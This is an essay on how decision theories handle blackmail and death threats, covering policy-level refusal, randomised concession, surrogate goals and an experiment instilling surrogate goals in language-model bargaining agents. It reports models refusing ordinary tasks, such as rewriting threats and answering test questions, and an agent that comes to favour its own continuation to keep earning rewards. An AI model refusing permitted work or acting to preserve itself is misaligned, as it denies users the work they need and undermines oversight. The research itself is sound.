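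Functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. To evaluate refusing, the agent supposes that the function outputs "refuse" and adjusts everything that depends on that output, including other people's predictions. Causal decision theory adjusts only the agent's act and its effects. Yudkowsky and Soares worked on functional decision theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) summarises it as telling an agent to pick the output that would have the best effects if every instance of its decision algorithm produced it. Levinstein and Soares later defended the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Journal of Philosophy, 2020), presenting it as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory.

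The problem closest to Alice's is mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that, once started, sends the victim a letter demanding $1,000. If the victim doesn't wire her the money within 24 hours, the program publishes the information, which costs each of them $1 million. She cannot stop the program once it starts. She predicts the victim's choices perfectly and starts the program only if she predicts payment.

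The program solves the usual problem of making a costly threat believable, because it carries out the threat whether or not the blackmailer still wants to. It also makes it very expensive for her to be wrong about whether she will be paid. With g at $1,000 and c at $1 million, she profits on average only if the chance of payment is above about 99.9%.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare Carl, who follows causal decision theory, with Fiona, who follows functional decision theory. Each imagines receiving the letter and considers both responses.

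| Response to the letter | Loss in Carl's comparison | Loss in Fiona's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refuse | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Carl takes the letter as given and reasons that the program is running whatever he does, so he pays. The blackmailer therefore knows she can safely blackmail him. Fiona reasons that if her decision function answered the letter with "refuse", the blackmailer would have predicted this and never started the program. She would refuse, so the blackmailer never sends her the letter. Evidential decision theory, which chooses the act that would be the best news, also recommends paying, because it takes the letter as given before comparing the acts.

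Fiona's response to a blackmail letter matters even if she never receives one, because the blackmailer predicts her response before deciding whether to send it. Soares and Fallenstein suggest thinking of an agent in her position as unable to tell whether it is facing the real threat or is part of the blackmailer's prediction. If it is part of the prediction, refusing prevents the threat.

Fiona doesn't believe that her refusal sends a signal into the past, or that she can control everything it correlates with. If refusers happened to live in a dangerous district, refusing would not move her there, so she would ignore the correlation. If Bob sent the same demand to everyone in her street without asking who would pay, his demand would not depend on her decision either, and she would compare paying with refusing much as Carl does.

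Defenders of causal decision theory reply that problems like this punish rational people. One could also invent a predictor who gives a million dollars to anyone who follows causal decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory wins against every such predictor. They claim only that theirs does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does, not on how it decides. Mechanical blackmail is fair in this sense, since the blackmailer would also leave alone someone who refused out of pride or stubbornness. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal definition of fairness. Their evidence that their theory does best is a set of worked examples and their failure to find a fair problem in which it loses.

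They also argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to refuse threats, it should be rational to act as if one were already bound. Binding takes foresight and money, and a threat may arrive before anyone has thought to prepare for it. Causal decision theorists can accept that Carl would be better off bound and still deny that he should refuse when he isn't bound.

### Replacing the secret with death

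In the examples so far, the victims could lose only money. Yudkowsky and Soares define their theory as maximising expected utility, and in another problem they value the loss of a life at $1 million. Alice can't use a value like that, because no finite sum gives survival lexical priority. But the theory's main contribution is its account of what would happen if the agent chose differently, and that account can be separated from how the outcomes are scored. Soares and Fallenstein assume ordinary utility for simplicity, but note that the problems of decision theory arise however one encodes preferences. Alice can make the same comparisons as Fiona and rank her options first by her chance of survival and then by money.

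Parfit's hitchhiker shows how deciding one act at a time can endanger an agent that puts staying alive first. Yudkowsky and Soares value a life at $1 million in this problem, but suppose Alice puts her survival above any amount of money. She is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once Alice is safely in the city, paying and not paying are equally safe, so if she considers only that choice, she keeps the $1,000. If she can foresee this in the desert, she cannot honestly promise to pay, and she has a 99% chance of being left to die. If her policy is to pay, that chance is 1%.

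Alice thus loses her life over $1,000, although she values her life above any sum of money. She applies her priorities correctly, but at the wrong point. The example supports following policies in general more than it supports refusing Bob, because keeping her promise to the driver costs her only money, while refusing a man with a gun risks her life.

In the paper's version of Death in Damascus, survival is at stake at the moment of choice. Death predicts people perfectly and will come for Alice tomorrow in whichever city he predicts she will be in. She can stay in Damascus or spend $1,000 on fleeing to Aleppo. She dies either way, so she stays and saves the money. Then somebody offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death cannot predict. If she lets it choose the city, she has a 50% chance of survival, and a survival-first agent should pay any price for that.

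An Alice who follows causal decision theory doesn't pay even a dollar for the coin. She treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so whatever she believes about it, one city seems to offer at least a 50% chance of escape. The coin therefore appears to add nothing to her safety, and she keeps her dollar and dies. An Alice who buys the coin has the same priorities, so giving survival lexical priority does not settle which decision theory she should use.

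Mechanical blackmail becomes a death threat if Bob replaces the program with a device that kills Alice after 24 hours unless she wires him $1,000. He cannot stop the device once it starts, and he would go to prison for murder if it killed her. He predicts perfectly whether she will pay, and starts the device only if she will. Suppose the device always kills her if she doesn't pay, and has a 1% chance of killing her by accident even if she does.

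| Alice's policy | Does Bob start the device? | Chance that it kills her | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concede | Yes | 1% | $1,000 |
| Refuse | No | 0% | $0 |

If she considers only the encounter, with the device already running, she pays at once, because refusing means certain death (e is 100%) and paying carries a 1% risk (q). If she compares policies instead, e no longer matters, because Bob never threatens her if her policy is to refuse. Refusing is therefore the better policy for survival, even without counting the money.

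Conceding may be far more dangerous than this, because Bob can also demand errands almost as deadly as the device. With perfect prediction, a reputation for conceding exposes Alice to all of that danger, while a reputation for refusing exposes her to none.

If conceding is perfectly safe, q is zero and the two policies tie on survival. Alice then decides by money, which favours refusal even if Bob wants only a cent. The objection that she may not trade a higher chance of death for a lesser good doesn't apply, because her chance of death is zero under both policies. She refuses under the same strict priority that would lead her to hand over everything to avoid a tiny extra risk, because conceding here makes her no safer.

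If Bob can predict Alice perfectly, making an exception for threats to her life would be dangerous. If she refused only threats to her property, Bob would have no reason to threaten her house, but he would still have a reason to threaten her life.

### What has to be true

The tie depends on perfect prediction. If the predictor can err, a refuser can be threatened by mistake and killed, so refusing carries some risk of death that has to be weighed against q. Even when only money is at stake, Fiona should pay in mechanical blackmail if the blackmailer has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistaking a refuser for someone who would pay. Soares and Fallenstein point out that these problems can arise with imperfect predictors, such as programmers who foresee their own system's choices with 90% accuracy. But prediction may have to be much more accurate to make refusal safe than to make policy-level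 reasoning relevant.

Alice also has to know whether Bob's threat depends on her policy. Functional decision theory takes a map of such dependencies as given, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe inferring that map from evidence as perhaps the theory's largest open problem. The dependence is fairly clear between two copies of the same program. It is less clear with Bob, who may have read Alice's diary or may have guessed from the size of her house that she would pay. He would have made that guess whatever her policy was.

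Bob must also want the concession and lose by carrying out the threat. If he profits from her death, c is negative and he still gains by threatening a known refuser. The same is true if killing one refuser frightens enough other people into giving in to him. He must also consider how she would respond before he commits to the threat. If he commits regardless of her policy, it won't deter him.

Finally, Alice must really be willing to refuse, not just announce that she will. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* explains the familiar point that being irrational can sometimes leave a person better off. On the standard view, refusing blackmail is one example. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that refusing is irrational, but both sides agree that the benefit goes to people who would actually refuse. If Alice would pay once she heard the device ticking, a perfect predictor would predict this, and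 Bob would start the device.

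## Policies between always conceding and always refusing

If someone threatens a known refuser by mistake, the refuser faces the full execution risk, e. Alice can reduce that danger by refusing only some of the time, or by giving Bob something other than her life to threaten.

### Refusing at random

One rule, from Yudkowsky's fiction, is to concede just often enough that someone who makes threats gains slightly less than someone who deals fairly. The rule is easiest to understand in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split $10 and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing.

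Suppose a proposer offers a responder a share of $10, both get nothing if she refuses, and she thinks $5 each is fair. If she accepts anything, she will get poor offers, and if she rejects everything below $5, she gets nothing from people who offer less. She can instead accept a low offer just often enough that the proposer averages slightly less than $5. An offer of $4 leaves him $6, so she accepts it slightly less than 5/6 of the time. If she accepts it 80% of the time, she averages $3.20 and he averages $4.80, so he would have done better to offer $5. An offer of $1 leaves him $9, so she accepts it slightly less than 5/9 of the time.

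The same rule works in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other. If neither swerves, each loses 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5, and if both swerve, nobody gains or loses anything. A fair arrangement is to toss a coin for who swerves, which is worth 2 to each on average. Now suppose that one driver commits himself to going straight. If the other swerves with a probability of 97%, he can expect

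0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85,

which is less than the 2 he would have got from the coin. The driver who randomises loses 3.97 on average, compared with 100 if she never swerves. Always swerving would cost her only 1, but then his commitment would be worth 5 to him. Her odds stay the same even if he commits himself before she has thought about the game, because otherwise he would gain by committing early.

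In a death threat, fair dealing means leaving Alice alone, which is worth nothing to Bob. Suppose he gains 5 if she concedes (g) and loses 100 if he carries out the threat (c). By the profit condition, he profits only if she concedes more than 100/105 of the time, or about 95.2%. If she refuses 5% of the time, he loses 0.25 on average (0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 100 = −0.25).

Bob might threaten Alice despite her policy, perhaps because he hasn't heard of it. If he always kills those who refuse and never those who pay, refusing every threat gets her killed every time this happens, while refusing 5% of threats gets her killed about one time in twenty. If both policies deter Bob equally well, a survival-first agent should therefore prefer to randomise.

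How often she has to refuse depends on what Bob wants. The rates below assume he would pay $900,000 to avoid prison, as in the earlier example.

| Bob's demand | Alice must refuse more than |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.11% of the time |
| $100,000 | 10% |
| $900,000 | 50% |
| $8.1 million | 90% |

Alice therefore needs a different rate for each size of demand. Her policy is almost as safe as always conceding when the demand is small, but nearly as dangerous as always refusing when it is $8.1 million.

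Randomising helps Alice less if Bob often bluffs, because she has to refuse more often to make his threats unprofitable. Suppose Bob gains 5 from a concession and loses 100 by killing Alice, as before, but carries out only a fifth of his threats. He then loses 20 on average from each refusal, so she has to refuse more than 20% of the time. At that rate, her chance of dying from a threat is about 4% (20% of 20%), compared with 20% if she always refused. If he carries out only one threat in 100, she has to refuse more than 83% of the time, and her chance of dying is about 0.83%, compared with 1% if she always refused.

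For an agent with strict priorities, there is no best refusal rate. If mistaken threats are possible, Alice is safer refusing 4.8% of the time than 5%, and safer still at 4.77%. She has to stay above the threshold, because at exactly that rate Bob breaks even and has no reason not to threaten her. But any rate above the threshold can be lowered slightly and still deter him. In practice, she needs a margin because she may have misjudged him. If killing her would cost Bob 95 instead of 100, the threshold is 5%, and a refusal rate of 4.8% leaves him with a small profit.

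### What Alice and Bob have to know

To set a cautious refusal rate, Alice needs at least rough limits on what Bob could gain and lose. If she is sure that he would gain at most $100,000 and that killing her would cost him at least $300,000, refusing slightly more than 25% of the time makes the threat unprofitable. If she knows nothing about his gains and costs, she must always refuse under this rule, so she faces the full risk of a threat being carried out when she understands the threatener least.

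Bob has to know Alice's odds, and he would learn them very slowly by watching her. If she concedes 95% of the time, there is a 36% chance that she will concede to 20 threats in a row. Someone who saw only those 20 concessions would have little reason to think that she ever refuses. A run of concessions has to reach 59 before it is less than 5% likely under her policy. Bob could check the odds directly if Alice were a program whose code he could read, or if someone he trusted made the draw for her in public. He would also have to believe that she would refuse when the draw came out that way.

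She must also draw only once for each demand and keep to the result, however often Bob repeats it. Suppose that when Alice refuses, Bob repeats the threat before carrying it out. If she draws again, she refuses twice in a row only 0.25% of the time, and Bob can expect to gain 0.9975 × 5 − 0.0025 × 100, or about 4.74.

That is harder to apply in ordinary bargaining, where people have honest reasons to improve an offer. A proposer splitting $10 in the ultimatum game might offer $1 first, then $5 if the responder refuses. If she accepts the first offer half the time and always accepts the second, he averages $7. But if she ignores every second offer, she will miss good deals with people who have learned something new.

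People may also disagree about what is fair. *Cooperative Oracles*, which formalises and generalises an earlier idea of Yudkowsky's, gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited. Two honest players can have different fair sets, and they then lose some deals under randomised rejection, though fewer than under outright rejection. Death threats raise this problem less often. Bob may believe that Alice owes him the money, but she can make his threat unprofitable without settling whether he is right, because she bases her odds of paying on what he stands to gain and lose.

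### Surrogate goals

Randomised refusal still leaves Alice's life at stake. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann proposes changing what Bob threatens. Alice comes to care strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter exists. Bob then threatens to make one unless she pays. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, the sphere she hates will exist, but she will still be alive.

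Alice may well pay to prevent the sphere. Baumann says the method deals only with the harm done when threateners carry out their threats, and leaves the loss of resources to other measures. A survival-first agent accepts losing resources as long as she is safer. Bob's device, for example, had a 1% chance of killing Alice by accident even if she paid. If he replaces it with a machine that casts platinum spheres, the same accident produces a sphere, and her chance of dying from the device falls to zero.

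The new goal should not interfere with Alice's other goals until someone threatens to make a sphere of exactly that size, because such spheres hardly ever occur naturally. She could also adopt a dormant version of the goal, in which she minds only spheres that someone makes to carry out a threat, but she would then need a reliable way to recognise threats.

The surrogate goal also has to be separate from survival. If Alice chose "prevent murder", a single death threat would target both goals. Even with the sphere, Bob might add a threat to her life to increase the pressure. Baumann therefore suggests that Alice should dislike larger spheres more, without any upper limit, so that Bob can raise the stakes by threatening a bigger sphere instead.

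The change must also be credible. If Bob thinks she is pretending, he will threaten her life as before. She still cares about her life and responds as she would have without the new goal, so she is no worse off. But once she cares about spheres, she has a reason to hide it, because anyone who knows can use it against her, so it is easier for her to announce the change before she makes it. An AI system could have the surrogate goal from the start, and a threatener might confirm this by running an accurate simulation of the system.

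Finally, Baumann wants the change to leave threats about as attractive as they were. Making a sphere is legal and killing Alice is not, so the new goal could bring her more threats. If it made threats less profitable, threateners might punish her for adopting it. They would target her life, because she does not care about spheres before she adopts the goal. The attractiveness of threats can also change over time, for instance if better mining makes platinum cheap. Baumann suggests a rule that picks a suitable surrogate goal for the circumstances, though he admits that the details are difficult to get right.

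For a survival-first agent, additional threats matter mainly because conceding can itself be dangerous. If paying is perfectly safe, ten sphere threats leave Alice poorer but in no more danger than one. If Bob instead demands dangerous errands, each additional concession could kill her.

If Alice's relatives also want her to live, Bob may still prefer to threaten her life, because that puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make her sphere worries only Alice. The relatives could adopt surrogate goals too, but these would have to overlap in the same way as the family's original goals. Baumann does not know how a large number of agents would agree on such a scheme, or what would stop some of them from choosing a less popular surrogate goal to avoid threats.

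### Where the sphere ranks

In Baumann's description, Alice adds her dislike of the sphere to her existing utility function and gives it enough weight to attract Bob's threats. A survival-first agent ranks her goals, so she has to decide where in the ranking to put the sphere.

Suppose Alice ranks preventing the sphere below survival but above money. If paying and refusing are equally safe, Bob can get all her savings by threatening to make a sphere. But if going to the bank adds a one-in-a-billion chance of death, she refuses, because preventing the sphere cannot make up for that risk. Nor would she carry a package past armed guards to prevent one. Bob could get both the money and the errand by threatening to kill her, so he has a good reason to keep threatening her life. He would switch to the sphere only if it were so much easier for him that it made up for the weaker pressure. Ignoring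 very small risks would let Alice go to the bank, but it would not make her run dangerous errands. A goal ranked below survival is therefore likely to divert only some of the threats away from her life.

If Alice instead treats a sphere as exactly as bad as her own death and minimises the combined chance of the two, Bob can get as much from a sphere threat as from an equally likely death threat. But she would also accept an errand with a 15% chance of death to avoid a 20% chance of a sphere, so she no longer puts survival first.

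Baumann's suggestion of making larger spheres worse goes further still, because a large enough sphere would be worse than death. A commenter on Baumann's post points out that an agent with a surrogate goal might destroy itself if it thought the danger of threatened spheres outweighed its reasons to survive. A reply suggests choosing a surrogate goal that is about as hard for threateners to attack as the agent's most important original goal. Under extortion, the agent would then destroy itself only in roughly the cases where its original goals would also have favoured it. Alice's original goals would never have favoured it, so any surrogate goal that could lead her to destroy herself has failed.

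She might also try to remove the surrogate goal. Yudkowsky, whose objection Baumann discusses, argues that she has a reason to do so, because the sphere would exist only if someone wanted to threaten her with it. If she stopped caring about the sphere, the threat would no longer work. Baumann replies that she could also care about keeping her new goals, though it is not clear how best to build in such a commitment. A survival-first agent also has a reason to keep the surrogate goal, because removing it could bring back threats to her life.

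Alice doesn't have to decide where to rank the sphere if she follows updateless decision theory. She only needs a policy of answering a sphere threat as she would have answered a death threat that was equally burdensome for Bob. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this a concession-equivalent policy in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. If the policy leads Bob to leave his gun at home and doesn't attract more threats, it can lower her total chance of death. That gives her enough reason to follow it while still putting survival first and placing no value on the sphere itself.

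Such a policy is easier to keep than a refusal policy when Bob wants only money. Once he has threatened to make the sphere, by act-level reasoning Alice should ignore him, since nothing she cares about is in danger. But keeping to the policy only means handing over money and perhaps taking the small risk of a trip to the bank, while keeping to a refusal policy means defying a gun. The difference largely disappears when Bob wants a dangerous errand done. If Alice would risk her life on the errand under a death threat but not under a sphere threat, Bob will use the gun, so the policy has to require her to take that risk under a sphere threat too.

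Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, which the Center on Long-Term Risk describes as a change to the way agents negotiate that makes them all better off, whatever strategies they started with. The idea is to make conflict less harmful while bargaining as if it were still as harmful as before. Alice and Bob don't have to agree on what is fair, unlike when they divide money or play Chicken. But if Alice knows that refusing will now only produce a sphere, she has a reason to refuse more often, and if Bob expects this, he will go back to threatening her life. The Center considers it an open question how to rule out such changes. It also suggests that agents may have to adopt surrogate goals before they make any other bargaining commitments. An agent that decides how much to demand before it has a surrogate goal has nothing to lose from later surrogate threats, so it may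 demand too much.

How much the surrogate goal protects Alice depends on how often she would otherwise refuse. If she always concedes when refusing is more dangerous, Bob rarely has a reason to carry out his threat, and the goal protects her mainly from accidents and from being shot after she has conceded. The goal helps more if she refuses at random. Suppose Bob loses 100 by making the sphere, as he would by killing her, and she refuses 5% of sphere threats. The threat is still unprofitable, but if he makes it by mistake, one time in twenty she ends up with a sphere instead of dying. Baumann recommends adopting a surrogate goal before trying measures that make threats less profitable, so that the goal can also deflect any punishment for those measures.

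### An experiment with language models

Researchers can test whether a language model responds to both kinds of threat in the same way. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make models treat a threat to burn money as seriously as an ordinary threat. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that David, who owns a restaurant, buy an expensive entry in its business directory. The company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about his restaurant in the ordinary version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in the surrogate version.

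The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. Another was fine-tuning, or further training, on examples that paired surrogate threats with responses like those the model gave to ordinary threats.

The remaining two methods split the task into three prompts. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, and if so, it rewrote that threat as the corresponding ordinary one. It then answered the rewritten scenario without seeing the original. Oesterheld and colleagues separated the steps partly because a model that knows the threat is harmless might be less willing to give in. In one of the two methods, they also fine-tuned the model that did the rewriting.

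The three-step method is close to Alice's policy of answering a sphere threat as if it were a death threat. The model that makes the final decision doesn't need a preference about burnt money, because it receives only an ordinary threat.

The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all from 2023 or 2024, and the fine-tuning experiments used only GPT-3.5. For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 answers and recorded how often the model gave in. They then compared the rate for surrogate threats under each method with the model's original rate for ordinary threats. To measure the gap, they averaged the squared differences and corrected for the noise from having only 20 answers. A value of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

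Fine-tuning matched the two rates most closely, with the three-step method a close second and the simple prompt far behind. The order was the same across models. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while the simple prompt changed them considerably. GPT-3.5 did better after training on its own answers than on answers from the more powerful GPT-4. With the three-step method, however, GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threat, so only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results.

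Oesterheld and colleagues also checked whether the surrogate goal met one of Baumann's conditions, that it not interfere with other decisions. They wrote 1,216 scenarios in which nobody had made a threat but a model could prevent money from burning, and measured how much the surrogate goal changed the model's choices.

| Method | Approximate change in choices |
|---|---|
| Three separate steps | at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
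| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | slightly over 5 |
| Fine-tuning | about 9 |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | over 10 |

The three-step method and fine-tuning had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt greatly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, apparently because the model refused to answer more often, but it did not lower GPT-4's. The researchers favour the three-step method, which came close to fine-tuning on the main measure and had the fewest side effects.

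In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to ordinary threats, which would have made the comparison trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore added instructions with examples of which threats to ignore and which to take seriously. The results show how well each method transfers a pattern of responses from one kind of threat to another, but not how the models would respond without those instructions.

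The instructions also told the models to maximise expected utility, so the experiment did not test an agent that puts survival first. The models could only give in or not, whereas a real target might go to the police or answer a hostile advertising campaign with one of its own. Oesterheld and colleagues note that it is less clear what the equivalents of these responses would be for a surrogate threat.

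The scenarios also fixed each threat in advance, so the experiment did not test whether a threatener would choose to burn money instead of spreading rumours. In the version tested, he would have no reason to prefer either, since the model is meant to respond to both in the same way. The researchers suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, so that threateners would prefer to target the surrogate. For Alice, that would mean sometimes refusing to pay at gunpoint when paying would be safer. She could instead make the sphere threat slightly easier for Bob to carry out than killing her, but then she might face more threats.

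## When fewer threats mean a lower chance of death

For most people, a refusal policy can be worthwhile even if it makes them slightly less safe, because it also saves them money. Suppose Alice were an ordinary person who treated her own death as a loss of $10 million. If she concedes, she faces ten threats a year, each of which costs her $100,000 and carries a 0.2% chance of death. She loses $1 million a year in payments and an average of $200,000 a year from the risk of death. If she refuses, each threat that still arrives has a 50% chance of killing her, for an average loss of $5 million per threat. Refusing is better for her if fewer than 0.24 threats a year remain, or about one every four years.

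If Alice puts survival first, the $1 million matters to her only when the two policies are equally safe. Otherwise, refusal is better for her only if it lowers her chance of death. Receiving fewer threats doesn't guarantee this, because each remaining threat is far more dangerous to someone who refuses it. The figures here and below are illustrations, not estimates of real dangers.

### The break-even rate

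Suppose threats arrive at random, at an average of n a year, and each one kills Alice with the same chance, r, whatever has happened before. Fatal threats then also arrive at random, at an average of n × r a year, and her chance of getting through a year without one is exp(−n × r). She is safer when n × r is smaller. For a conceder this product is n_C × q, and for a refuser it is n_R × e, so refusing is safer only if

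n_R × e < n_C × q.

With ten threats a year and a concession risk of 0.2%, n_C × q is 0.02, so Alice has about a 2% chance of dying each year if she concedes. If e is 50%, refusing gives her a lower chance of death only if n_R is below 0.04, or fewer than one threat every 25 years. Refusal must therefore prevent more than 99.6% of the threats.

The ordinary Alice could put up with six times as many. If an agent values its life at V and loses D with each concession, refusing is better when n_R is below n_C × (q + D/V) / e. D/V approaches zero as V rises, and it drops out of the formula for an agent that gives survival lexical priority.

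The share of threats that remains, n_R / n_C, must be less than q / e. The table shows what this requires when e is 50% and a conceder faces ten threats a year.

| Concession risk (q) | Remaining threats a year must be below | Share of threats refusal must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.04 | more than 99.6% |
| 1% | 0.2 | more than 98% |
| 5% | 1 | more than 90% |
| 15% | 3 | more than 70% |
| 40% | 8 | more than 20% |

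In a single encounter, Alice's critical risk is close to q, so she concedes whether refusing is slightly or vastly more dangerous. When she compares policies, the size of that difference matters. If conceding is nearly as deadly as refusing, even a modest drop in threats justifies refusing.

In this comparison, e must be the execution risk for the threats that a refuser still receives. Suppose almost all of Alice's ten threats come from people who would kill her half the time if she refused, but who would leave a known refuser alone. The rest, about three in a century, come from fanatics who ignore her policy and always kill those who refuse. Refusing cuts the rate to 0.03 threats a year, which would pass the test if e were 50%. Because e for the remaining threats is 100%, n_R × e is 0.03 and conceding is safer.

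Alice may also live somewhere with far fewer threats. Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), warns against a similar mistake about retaliation. People are used to deterrence in repeated settings such as criminal punishment, where carrying out one threat makes the next more believable. A country that has just suffered an all-out nuclear attack may have no later attack to deter, and so may lack this reason to retaliate.

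If Alice will face at most one death threat in her life, n_C and n_R are the chances that she faces one. Suppose the chance is 40% if she would concede and 1% if she would refuse. With q at 1% and e at 50%, her chance of dying from a threat is 0.4% if she would concede and 0.5% if she would refuse. Being disposed to refuse therefore makes a threat 97.5% less likely but slightly raises her chance of dying from one.

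### A predictor that sometimes errs

In mechanical blackmail, a perfect predictor never threatens a refuser, so e doesn't matter. Now suppose Bob predicts Alice's response correctly with probability a, whatever her policy, and threatens her only if he predicts that she will pay. As before, once he starts his device, it always kills a refuser.

A conceding Alice receives the threat with probability a and then dies with probability q. A refusing Alice receives it only when Bob errs, with probability 1 − a, and then dies for certain. Refusing is safer if 1 − a < a × q, which means that

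a > 1 / (1 + q).

If conceding carries a 1% chance of death (q), refusing is safer only when Bob's accuracy exceeds about 99.01%. If q is 0.2%, the threshold is about 99.8%. The required accuracy falls if Bob's device sometimes fails, since the general condition is a > e / (e + q), where a is Bob's accuracy and e is the chance that the device works. With e at 50% and q at 1%, about 98% is enough. The programmers in Soares and Fallenstein's example foresee their system's choices with 90% accuracy, well below these thresholds. Against a predictor of that accuracy who always kills refusers, refusing is safer only if conceding carries more than an 11% chance of death.

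The mistake that matters most to Alice is Bob threatening someone who would refuse, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often he makes it. Bob might be so cautious that he threatens only half the people who would pay, but just one in 1,000 of those who would refuse. With q at 1% and e at 100%, a conceder then has a 0.5% chance of dying and a refuser a 0.1% chance. Refusing is safer even though Bob misjudges half the conceders. If killing someone would be very bad for him, he has a reason to be this cautious.

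If q is exactly zero, conceding leaves Alice with no chance of dying from threats, while refusing leaves her with some chance even if only one threat in a million years might reach her and kill her. The ordinary Alice would still refuse if fewer than 0.2 threats a year remained. A survival-first agent therefore has a case for refusing only if conceding is dangerous.

### Why conceding can be fatal

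Bob may kill Alice after she has paid because she can identify him. Parfit discusses an example of this, which he calls Schelling's Case, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. It would be irrational to ignore the threat, but if the man opens the safe, the robber may still kill the whole family to reduce his chance of being caught.

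Parfit claims that a man threatened by a robber should take a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. The robber would see that threatening him was pointless. The robber would also be less likely to kill anyone, since he couldn't commit his crime and the man couldn't call the police.

The drug does more for the man than a firm resolve to refuse would, because it also leaves him unable to call the police or describe the robber to them. Suppose that Alice, in his place, has a 5% chance of dying if she opens the safe, 20% if she refuses while sober, and 2% if she takes the drug, counting anything dangerous she might do under its influence. She should take the drug. But refusing while sober is four times as dangerous as opening the safe, so the example doesn't support refusing without the drug.

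Parfit imagines the drugged man burning his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beating his children because he loves them. The philosopher David Gauthier replied that these acts benefit the man because they convince the robber that threats won't work. Parfit then changes the example so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The man then still benefits from being in the drugged state, but no longer from the acts. For Alice, such acts count against taking the drug only if they might kill her or leave her without something she needs to survive.

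Conceding can also kill Alice if what Bob demands is dangerous. Suppose he and others like him order her to run ten errands a year, each with a 15% chance of death, and e is 50%. If she always obeys, her chance of surviving the year is only about 22%. By the break-even rule, refusing is safer if it reduces such threats to fewer than three a year. A refusal policy is therefore much easier for Alice to justify when threateners demand the most dangerous errands she would accept.

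That doesn't mean that she should refuse everything. She could refuse errands and continue to pay money. Suppose threateners respond by making ten demands for money a year, each with a concession risk of 0.2%, while one errand threat still arrives every two years. Her yearly total is

10 × 0.002 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.27,

which gives her about a 76% chance of surviving the year. Refusing the demands for money as well would remove the 0.02 from this total, but it would add half of however many of those threats remained. It would make her safer only if fewer than 0.04 remained a year, the same limit as before. So even when refusing dangerous demands makes her much safer, she needs a separate comparison for the safe ones.

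### Running out of reserves

Paying money can kill Alice too, if she later runs out of what she needs to live on. The standard model for this is gambler's ruin. At each step, Alice has a 55% chance of gaining one unit and a 45% chance of losing one, and she dies if her reserve ever reaches zero.

Let h be the chance that her reserve ever falls to one unit below its present level. It may do so at once, with a 45% chance. Otherwise she gains a unit first and then has to fall by two, which has a chance of h × h, so

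h = 0.45 + 0.55 × h².

The solutions are 1 and 9/11. Since Alice gains on average, she has some chance of never falling below her present level, so h is 9/11. To be ruined from a reserve of 30, she has to fall by one unit 30 times, which has a chance of (9/11)³⁰, or about 0.24%. From a reserve of 20, the chance is about 1.8%.

Suppose Bob demands 10 units when Alice has 30, she expects no further threats, and he will certainly leave her alone if she pays. Paying raises her chance of ruin from 0.24% to 1.8%. If she refuses, she faces the execution risk e now and, if she survives, the 0.24% chance of ruin later. Refusing is therefore safer than paying when e is below about 1.6%.

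| Reserve before Bob's demand | Chance of ruin if she keeps it | Chance of ruin if she pays 10 units | Refusing is safer if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.03% | 0.24% | 0.2% |
| 30 | 0.24% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 13.4% | 12% |
| 10 | 13.4% | 100% | 100% |

A rich Alice should therefore give in to some threats that a poor Alice should defy. The first payment also makes the next one more dangerous. If Bob repeats his demand after she has paid him once, she has 20 units left and should refuse unless e is above about 12%. A survival-first agent that considered only the first payment would underestimate q.

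Regular demands can make it certain that Alice eventually runs out. She gains 0.1 units per step on average, so if threateners take that much or more, her reserve no longer tends to grow. A lone extortionist who hopes to collect for years has a reason to leave her enough to live on, but several who compete for her money have less reason to hold back. Someone who can borrow, or spend less as her savings shrink, is safer than Alice is in the model.

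*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* studies an agent in a similar position. Its rewards raise or lower a budget, and it has to stop when the budget reaches zero. It maximises its total reward over a fixed number of steps, so unlike Alice, it values survival only as a way to keep collecting rewards.

With a large enough budget, this agent ignores the danger and picks the action with the highest average reward. With a small budget and many steps left, it can prefer the safest action even when another has a higher average reward, because stopping would lose it so many future rewards. Conceding to threats shrinks the budget and can move an agent from the first case to the second. The agent may then give in to small dangers much as a survival-first agent would, although nobody gave it that priority.

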